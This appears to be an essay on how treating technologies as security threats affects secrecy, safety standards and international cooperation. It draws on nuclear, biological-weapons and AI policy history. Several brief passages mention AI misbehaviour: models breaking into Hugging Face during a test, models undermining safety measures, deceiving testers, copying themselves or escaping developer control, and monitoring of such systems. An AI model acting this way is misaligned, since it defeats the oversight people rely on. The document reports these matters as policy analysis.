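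On 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor began an electrical test at less than a third of the planned power, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The emergency shutdown needed 18 seconds to insert the rods fully. The Soviet commission cites a later study that found that, with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, a shutdown would have strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds. INSAG thinks inserting the rods was probably the final trigger for the reactor's destruction, though it accepts that this may never be certain.

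The Soviet government said nothing in public until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. It then became more open, offering information to the IAEA on 9 May and sending experts to present its account at a meeting in Vienna in August. The experts admitted some design flaws, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time, but they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods. They also accused the operators of breaking a ban on running the reactor at low power, but no such ban had existed. Soviet investigators had known about serious design faults since early June.

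INSAG found the Soviet explanation plausible and repeated much of it in its first report. It corrected the account in 1992 but still held that the operators had acted badly. Dyatlov, who had gone to prison for his part in the accident, complained that the corrected account still repeated an error about the cooling water.

In September 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries should help each other afterwards. Neither covers how operators within a country share what they have learned.

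It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy. INSAG blames poor communication, a weak regulator and a lack of what it calls safety culture, and does not name classification as a cause. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, says that officials treated reactor accidents as state secrets and hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators. It is a much weaker source, but its account fits the false explanation of the 1975 accident. Even so, openness helps only if the information reaches someone with the power and the will to act on it. The 1983 discovery did reach the plants, and the lessons of Three Mile Island were public, yet INSAG says the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

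### Secret from birth

In the United States, a document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Nuclear information is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it, so a scientist without a clearance could in principle have no right to keep his own discovery. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

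Congress first tried to leave basic science open and restrict only technical details, but found the line between them too hard to draw. The 1954 Act that replaced the original kept the principle but let officials publish information that posed no "undue risk", rather than only information that did no harm to defence. Congress relaxed the test partly because American industry wanted to build power stations.

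Most people have complied without a fight. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to. The government has gone to court against a publisher only once, in 1979, to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information, so no higher court has ruled on the doctrine.

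Secrecy law may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources. If anyone could download the model and extract the information, the weights might be secret from the moment of training. They add that a company that has publicly warned of such a risk would find it harder to claim ignorance.

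No equivalent law covers AI research in general. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass one, and that it would then face a serious constitutional challenge. American lawyers call stopping people from publishing a prior restraint, and courts allow it only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what nuclear bombs had already done, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI. A disaster might supply one, but the government would still have to show that a particular paper could cause the next disaster, which is much harder than showing that AI is dangerous.

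Some people want such a law to slow AI down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the 1946 Act as a precedent for restricting research that would advance general AI abilities, while leaving work on specific applications alone. Its officials would face the same problem that Congress failed to solve in 1946. Research into why a model misbehaves can also show how to make it more capable, so a broad rule would cover much safety work. The nuclear rules also offer a milder precedent. Scientists can openly study most new methods of separating isotopes, the step that produces bomb-grade uranium, until a method shows a reasonable chance of working at a useful scale, when the information becomes classified. A similar rule for AI would leave early research open, though someone would still have to judge when it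 should become secret.

### Scientists who objected

Clearances also give a government power over the people who do the work. In June 1945, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other countries. Days later, a panel of senior scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the government it could see no demonstration likely to end the war.

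In July, Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, where Groves held it until the beginning of August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. After the bombing, the Army classified the petition and refused to let Szilard publish it.

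Truman might well have rejected both appeals even if he had read them carefully, since he wanted to end the war quickly. But because the bomb was secret, nobody in Congress or the press could take up the scientists' case. The scientists had much more success once they could speak in public. That autumn, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition to the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large say over atomic energy and imposed severe secrecy rules. The bill failed, and Congress instead created a civilian commission, which still kept strict control of information.

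Oppenheimer kept working with the government and became the commission's most prominent adviser. In 1949, the advisory committee he chaired recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Four years later, a former congressional aide said he was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower cut off his access to secrets. At a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board questioned him about his past Communist associations, a lie he had told security officers in 1943, and his advice on the bomb. His lawyer had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when secret matters came up.

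The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired. Most commissioners said they were judging his character and associations, not his opinions, but the board had criticised his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, saying the process had been unfair.

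The government had real grounds for concern about Oppenheimer in 1954, since he had lied and spies had worked in his laboratory. But by revoking his clearance, it ended his influence without having to show that his advice was wrong. An AI researcher who advised against a military project could lose a clearance in the same way, and would have trouble explaining the dispute to outsiders.

### Critics with clearances

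Other scientists kept their clearances and still gave officials unwelcome advice. The JASON group, founded in 1960, consists mostly of university scientists who spend part of each summer studying technical problems for the US government. During the Vietnam War, four members concluded in a secret study that using tactical nuclear weapons there would do the United States more harm than good. In 1995, JASON concluded that the country could rely on its existing nuclear weapons without test explosions, which helped President Clinton decide to seek a complete ban on testing.

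JASON's members had some protection that Oppenheimer lacked. They had jobs elsewhere, worked as a group and chose their own new members. In 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a say in choosing members. JASON refused and lost DARPA's money, but soon found another sponsor in the Pentagon. When the Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in. The group has therefore depended on always having at least one part of the government that wanted its advice.

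This kind of influence also reaches few people. The Vietnam study stayed secret for more than thirty years, and it is not clear that it changed any decision. A minister can ignore a secret report with few political consequences.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's secret tests of models. These centres already have cleared staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department funds them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They could probably catch a technical mistake, but I would be less confident in them, or in anyone else in their position, in a dispute over whether the government should use a model at all.

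### New names for the safety institutes

In 2025, the British and American governments renamed the institutes they had set up to study AI safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Many AI safety researchers had feared a bigger change to work on the dangers that worry them most, but the institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI systems, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making systems follow human intentions.

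Early in the year, Just Security warned that a reported plan to dismiss about 500 people from the American institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would gut the government's expertise on AI. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, examining foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that might burden American companies. That autumn, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

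Lutnick dropped the word "safety" mainly in the name of innovation, so the change is not a clear case of security agencies taking over. Still, both institutes came to concentrate on harm by enemies and criminals. They could find a model's dangerous abilities before an attack, but they are less likely to study the ordinary unreliability that might cause an accident in a hospital, and other regulators may not have the experts to study it.

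### Who could get a clearance?

American AI laboratories rely heavily on people born abroad. In a study of leading AI researchers in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 per cent of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become American citizens. But the government gives clearances only to citizens, with limited exceptions. If, after a disaster, it required clearances for everyone working on the most capable models, the companies would lose many of their researchers, at least for months. The June order that barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models briefly had a similar effect.

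The Manhattan Project found ways to employ foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first reactor in 1942, while Italy was at war with the United States. Szilard and Franck had also come from abroad. One of the project's most damaging spies, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born member of the British team, but another, Theodore Hall, was born in New York. A government can clear foreign experts quickly if it wants them badly enough, but it may be less willing if the public blames a foreign country for the disaster.

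Secrecy might deter even researchers who are citizens. In 1970, the Defense Department reported that laboratories doing highly secret work were finding it harder to recruit the most capable people. Scientists build their reputations by publishing, so they have less reason to join a laboratory where they can't. Secrecy is a particular problem for safety research, because much of it takes place at universities and small independent groups that have no secure buildings and employ people from many countries. METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's monitoring because the company gave them access, which a rule limiting access to cleared staff might have prevented.

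### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Security competition may also lower safety standards for AI systems. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have used a supposed race with China to justify weaker standards than military and nuclear engineers already follow. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which people have to act.

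Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they normally accept in everyday life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic governments should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both.

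A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have borrowed the term for much broader claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures. They rarely put a number on these claims. In ordinary safety engineering, a protective system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Nobody can show anything like that for a chatbot that helps officers choose targets. Companies also keep secret how the model works, and the military classifies information about how it performs in use.

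This criticism is strongest for military systems, where an engineer can define the job and count the failures, and weaker for the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss much of the testing for general abilities as speculative, but such tests exposed Mythos Preview's hacking skills a year later, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one. A test of one narrow use would probably have missed both. It is also hard to set a numerical limit for an event that has never happened.

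Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's argument because it shows that rivalry does not automatically lower standards. They take this as proof that governments can do better, and they may be right, but it also suggests that the greater danger comes from letting the same people set the standard, apply it and keep the results secret. After an attack, military and intelligence agencies would be under even more pressure to deploy unproven systems, and if one failed, the report on the failure would probably be secret too.

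## Does treating AI as a national threat crowd out international cooperation?

Treating AI as a national threat often crowds out international cooperation, but much depends on which threat a government has in mind. Officials who fear a rival with better AI have reason to hurry and keep their work secret, while those who fear what AI could do in anyone's hands, including their own, have reason to bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1972 they signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union then broke on an enormous scale.

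### A threat to everyone

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization, or securitization on a scale larger than the nation, because their earlier theory dealt mostly with states and similar groups, which easily come to see each other as enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they argued that one very large conflict can absorb many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated a civil war in Angola or an election in Italy as part of a worldwide struggle between communism and the West.

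Protecting something larger than a nation doesn't guarantee cooperation, since a call to protect "the free world" can depend on having an enemy as much as a call to protect a country does. Fear of nuclear war and environmental collapse has also inspired attempts to protect all of humankind. Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* quotes Buzan and Wæver, who say that these attempts have rarely been able to compete with the claims of states. Someone who speaks for humanity usually lacks the foreign enemy and the obvious audience that a national leader has.

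Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed a theory of these failures in his doctoral thesis, and his summary of it appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the great powers decide together whether anyone will. Their leaders can see the technology as a threat to everyone, which calls for governments to restrain themselves, or see an enemy that has it as a threat to the nation, which calls for getting it first. When the national view prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

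Sears thought three things affected which description prevailed: how stable the distribution of power among states was, how strong the domestic groups on each side were, and what leaders believed about the threats they faced. He studied three cases in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He looked more briefly at others, including the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that a large nuclear war might cause).

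The AI case is unfinished, so the detailed evidence comes mainly from two episodes. Sears also defined failure as a response too weak to reduce or neutralise the danger, which makes it hard to classify a government that reduces a danger to humanity for purely national reasons. More seriously, rivalry might cause leaders both to describe a danger as a national threat and to fail to cooperate. If so, persuading them to describe it as a threat to humanity would change little.

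### The plan to share the atom

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project. He reasoned that the Soviets would eventually build a bomb anyway, and that approaching them early might win enough trust to prevent an arms race. Churchill disliked the idea. That September, the two leaders rejected it and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

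The idea returned after Hiroshima. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created an atomic energy commission. Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its advisers, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking.

Their report, published in March, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. The report rejected a ban policed by inspectors because a plant that makes fuel for power stations does much of the same work as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of people who would have good reason to deceive them. Under the proposal, any government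 running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs and perhaps a year's warning.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in the Senate, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto that punishment in the UN Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system of control was working. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), an article on nuclear politics, opens with those words.

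Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and arrange controls later, and the veto would stay.

Each side had reason to fear acting first. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs and trust Joseph Stalin not to build any. The Soviets would have had to let foreigners learn where their uranium and factories were while the United States still had its weapons. They also expected the United States and its friends to dominate the new authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

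Events outside the commission made agreement harder. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Truman told Baruch that the country should not give up its atomic bombs until it was sure nobody else could arm. In August he signed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain. The commission approved Baruch's approach on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

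### Was the national framing to blame?

The Baruch Plan's failure fits Sears's theory well. Leaders on both sides said atomic war could ruin civilisation but still treated the other government as the more urgent danger. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up six days before the commission's vote. Many historians doubt that any American offer would have stopped him. A fairer plan might have made refusal more embarrassing without making agreement likely.

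*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) offers a sociological explanation. States plan as if they will last forever, which the paper treats as a deeper cause than rivalry between two countries. A warning that humanity's time may run out challenges that assumption, so officials come to treat nuclear weapons as something people can live with indefinitely. This could explain why Britain, an American ally, also decided to build a bomb. Britain feared the Soviet Union, but its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, also wanted a weapon with a British flag on it.

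Another explanation is that the danger was not obvious enough. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Sears's work to examine how dangerous technologies become permanent. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that when scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence, and suggests that the same may be true of AI. AI also has far more everyday uses than the bomb, so it would be harder to persuade people to give it up. A disaster could settle some of the disagreement, but only about the kind of danger it revealed.

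Rival powers can still reach some agreements. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It let five countries keep theirs, so it restrained everyone else much more than it restrained the superpowers. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

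### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Some critics of national rivalry are also wary of security policy made in humanity's name. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply to Sears that "humanity" is not a neutral description of who needs protecting, because powerful governments are in the best position to decide what threatens humanity and what people must give up to protect it. Empires often claimed to be acting for civilisation, and Hobson and Corry warn that security measures taken for humanity could similarly become the work of "a global security elite" and extend the power of states that already dominate the world.

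Hobson and Corry also apply Corry's earlier distinction between threats and risks. They argue that emergency measures aimed at every possible danger to humanity, rather than at an enemy that can be defeated, could last indefinitely and reach into all parts of life. As an example, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay on the surveillance and policing a world might need if a single person could cause a catastrophe.

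The Baruch Plan shows why the worry is reasonable. Baruch presented it as a plan for the whole world, but it would have left the United States as the only country with bombs for several years. Current proposals for AI face a similar complaint. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Its members would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and deny AI chips to countries that refused to join. A country outside the group might see this as little different from an ordinary effort to stay ahead.

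This suggests that who gets a vote, who is inspected first and who receives the benefits will affect whether rivals believe an appeal to humanity. It does not make a national approach safer. Hobson and Corry describe a danger without measuring how often it occurs, and uneven control of a technology that could kill everyone may still be better than no control.

### What the documents say

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for these competing descriptions in 25 American texts and statements about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

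The clearest contrast was between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report referred to China 696 times, while the order dealt mainly with managing risks.

| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission | Biden's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
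| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Scientific and technical organisations more often described AI as a danger to everyone. Some framed it as a risk and called for research and international rules. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, came closer to framing it as a threat. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security issue. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments would do better to manage AI as a risk within ordinary politics, because this leaves more room for agreements between countries.

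The study supports the first half of that argument better than the second. It shows that different institutions use different language, as expected when one of them is a national-security commission. The highest share for militarization, 43.7 per cent, came from a congressional research report on AI and national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the texts themselves, all from one country, and used only CNN and *The New York Times* to represent the widely read press. They tried to include documents that took different positions, but 25 texts cannot represent everything officials said. They also found more threat language under Trump's first administration than under Biden, but thought they had too little evidence to determine why.

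Above all, the study does not measure cooperation. Biden's order used the language of risk, but his administration also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2024, while those restrictions were in force, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government can evidently make a limited agreement with a rival while competing with it.

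A larger comparison suggests that shared words may hide disagreements. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used software to map which terms appeared near each other in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health". In the American texts, it was most closely associated with "robustness", meaning how reliably a system works under difficult conditions. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, appeared most distinctively with "stability".

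Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. Europe certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system work well, and China manages a service that could disturb social order. If Guo and Zhang are right, two governments could sign a promise to keep AI safe and then do different things. That would make international agreements fragile even without a hostile rival.

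The American evidence is weak, however. Guo and Zhang's program moved a 15-word window through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, about what a single mention would produce. The European link between safety and health rests on far more text, with 975 windows containing "health". Official documents also describe what governments intend, and officials may enforce them differently. The comparison makes it plausible that translation will be a problem, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible. American and Soviet negotiators found ways to count each other's missiles despite deep political disagreements.

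### Can a forecast start a race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, "is a matter of national security" and that the United States must win. In his account, well-informed people could already see a contest with China coming. Gideon Futerman, a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, objected that the essay helped create the contest it predicted. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". By his reading, only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI itself posed to humanity, while three described a race with China.

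Drawing on Sears, Futerman argued that if officials accepted that national survival depended on getting superintelligence first, they would dismiss a pause or a joint international project without considering either. He also thought it would be hard to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead, because agencies trained to look for rivals would keep finding them. The Cold War offers some support for this. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was ahead, but the supposed gap helped justify a large build-up.

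Aschenbrenner's defenders reasonably reply that China would still be a rival if his essay had not mentioned it, and that an alarming forecast can be honest. He also wanted the United States to have a lead partly for safety, so that it could spend extra months making its systems controllable at the critical moment. Some people who share Futerman's worries about AI think officials in a Republican administration will listen to little besides national-security arguments. Sears's cases cannot settle the dispute, because leaders in 1946 distrusted each other without any such essay.

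The dispute widened in March 2025, when the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. If one came close, others could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen American industry.

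"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a national strategy that is partly meant to encourage restraint. It argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because that would provoke other countries. If the threat of sabotage by rivals worked, nobody would race recklessly to build superintelligence. The threat would be dangerous if governments misjudged how close a rival was. Secret research is harder to see than a missile launch, so a government could bomb a data centre by mistake. Fear of sabotage might also push developers to hide their work, which would make such mistakes more likely.

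Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, that both essays treated control by security agencies as almost inevitable when it was still a choice. The American government was spending little on military AI, private investors were paying for progress, and many of Trump's supporters in the technology industry disliked state control. China also seemed to be leaving much of its AI industry to the market.

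Leicht also pointed out who benefited from the prediction. Established AI companies could use security requirements to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could expect more work. Wang's company had just won a major defence contract. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans would accept restrictions on AI as a strategic weapon that they would reject if it were treated as a commercial product. Once enough influential people expected security agencies to take over, others would write their proposals to suit those agencies, and the prediction would start to come true.

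People with a motive for making a prediction can still be right. Leicht accepted that some motives were sincere and that an external shock could overcome the barriers he described. Events in 2026 supported both sides of the argument. Security officials took a much larger role, but they were reacting mainly to what new models could do to computer networks, and would probably have been alarmed without reading either essay. Influential forecasts may matter most when officials decide how to interpret a threat. The commission that advises Congress on China called for its Manhattan-style programme five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, though nothing proves that he inspired it.

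Talk of a race can also weaken the domestic rules that governments bring to international talks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief in both the United States and China that regulation helps the other side win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states after supporters warned that China might otherwise get ahead, but the ban did not become law. Abiri argues that this thinking reduces international cooperation to little more than declarations of principle.

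Abiri's strongest argument is that leads in AI are short, so a country might permanently weaken its safeguards for a few months' advantage. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But a narrow gap also makes each side more anxious about the next model, and governments may think a few months is enough if they expect AI to speed up its own development. Another study that Hatz reviews finds that races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In its model, spending on safety can even increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy an immature system sooner.

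### The selfish case for a ban

Lewis-Jones wants governments to put humanity's survival above deterrence, but concludes that they will do so only if they see it as in their national interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how that might happen with AI. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon might require AI companies to block dangerous requests and laboratories to check DNA orders. These rules would protect its own citizens, but also people elsewhere. Several governments might then discover that they want the same thing.

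Biological weapons are the best precedent. By the late 1960s the United States had a large programme to develop them. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah, apparently after a nerve gas test. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the accident also drew public attention to the biological programme. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that summer, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered a review of American policy.

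The review gave Nixon reasons of national self-interest to end the biological weapons programme. Germs act slowly, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, and American research could show poorer countries how to make them. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited American research to defence and ordered plans for destroying the stocks.

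The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this condition in 1971. It and the United States submitted identical drafts that August, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes, and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

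Here national security led to cooperation without countries first having to agree about the fate of humanity. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the United States gave up a weapon its generals did not much want and kept one they did. Giving up advanced AI would be a much greater sacrifice, since it is valuable to companies, armies and hospitals. The precedent is therefore better for narrow dangers, such as AI helping terrorists make weapons, than for a halt to AI development. Similarly, an American government might secure model weights to stop China from copying a model, which would also make the model harder for criminals to steal.

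### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had wanted to abolish that veto for atomic energy, and the Soviet refusal had helped defeat his plan. The convention's negotiators reached an agreement by leaving the veto in place.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

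American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had hidden their programme better.

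Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that the American decision left the world with a lower absolute risk of biological attack. That is hard to reconcile with the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program, at least for the first two decades. The convention helped make biological weapons disreputable, and few governments have pursued them openly since. But Nixon's restraint did not persuade Soviet leaders, whose own restraint mattered most, because they had no way to verify it.

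AI would be difficult to check in some of the same ways as biological weapons. A data centre that trains a medical model can also train one for hacking, just as a laboratory that grows microbes for vaccines can grow them for weapons. Large data centres are easier to find than fermenters because they need enormous amounts of electricity and rare chips. But inspectors would still have to learn what the computers were doing, which would mean letting them near the secrets that governments become most protective of after an attack.

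### Scientists after a disaster

Scientists have kept up some contact between the rival countries. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. They met and issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, and met again in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they proposed limits for all AI systems, including bans on copying themselves without human approval and on helping to make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the first three statements as presenting AI as a risk to humanity without calling for extraordinary measures.

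If investigators concluded that a disaster was an accident, these meetings could become more useful. Governments would want to know whether their own systems might fail in the same way, and the participants would already know whom to ask. After Chernobyl, Cold War rivals quickly agreed on two conventions. Governments might have an even stronger shared interest if a system escaped its developer's control, since copies could spread to computers in any country.

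If Americans blamed China for the disaster, or the Chinese blamed the United States, meetings between Western and Chinese AI researchers could look like help for the enemy. Western researchers might lose funding or clearances for attending, and Chinese researchers might not get permission to travel. Companies would be nervous about letting employees discuss a model's failures with foreigners. The meetings could end without either government banning them if enough participants decided that going was unwise.

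Something similar happened after COVID-19 appeared, when scientists lost contact with each other and access to evidence they badly needed. In April 2020, as American officials accused a laboratory in Wuhan of causing the pandemic, the US government ended a grant that had supported bat virus research there. In July 2021, China rejected the World Health Organization's plan for the second stage of its inquiry into the virus's origin, which would have included laboratory audits.

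Private contacts can survive better than official ones. In 1980, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings with its Soviet counterpart for six months. The same year it set up an arms control committee, whose members began meeting Soviet scientists privately in 1981 and kept meeting them through some of the tensest years of the Cold War. IDAIS could also continue quietly, though its participants would then have less influence on public opinion.

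Any dialogue that survived would probably have to cover fewer topics. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Researchers from rival countries could still compare broad findings about why models deceive their testers, but they would find it much harder to work together on protecting model weights or on safeguards built into military systems.

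## When has security attention made a dangerous technology safer?

Military and security agencies have improved safety most when their own people were dying in the accidents. Until 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, and it has lost only one since. Security attention usually brought money, but it did less for safety when the danger came from an enemy or fell mainly on the public. Four of the five cases here involve weapons or warships. The fifth, HIV/AIDS, shows what happens to the people affected when governments describe a problem as a threat to security.

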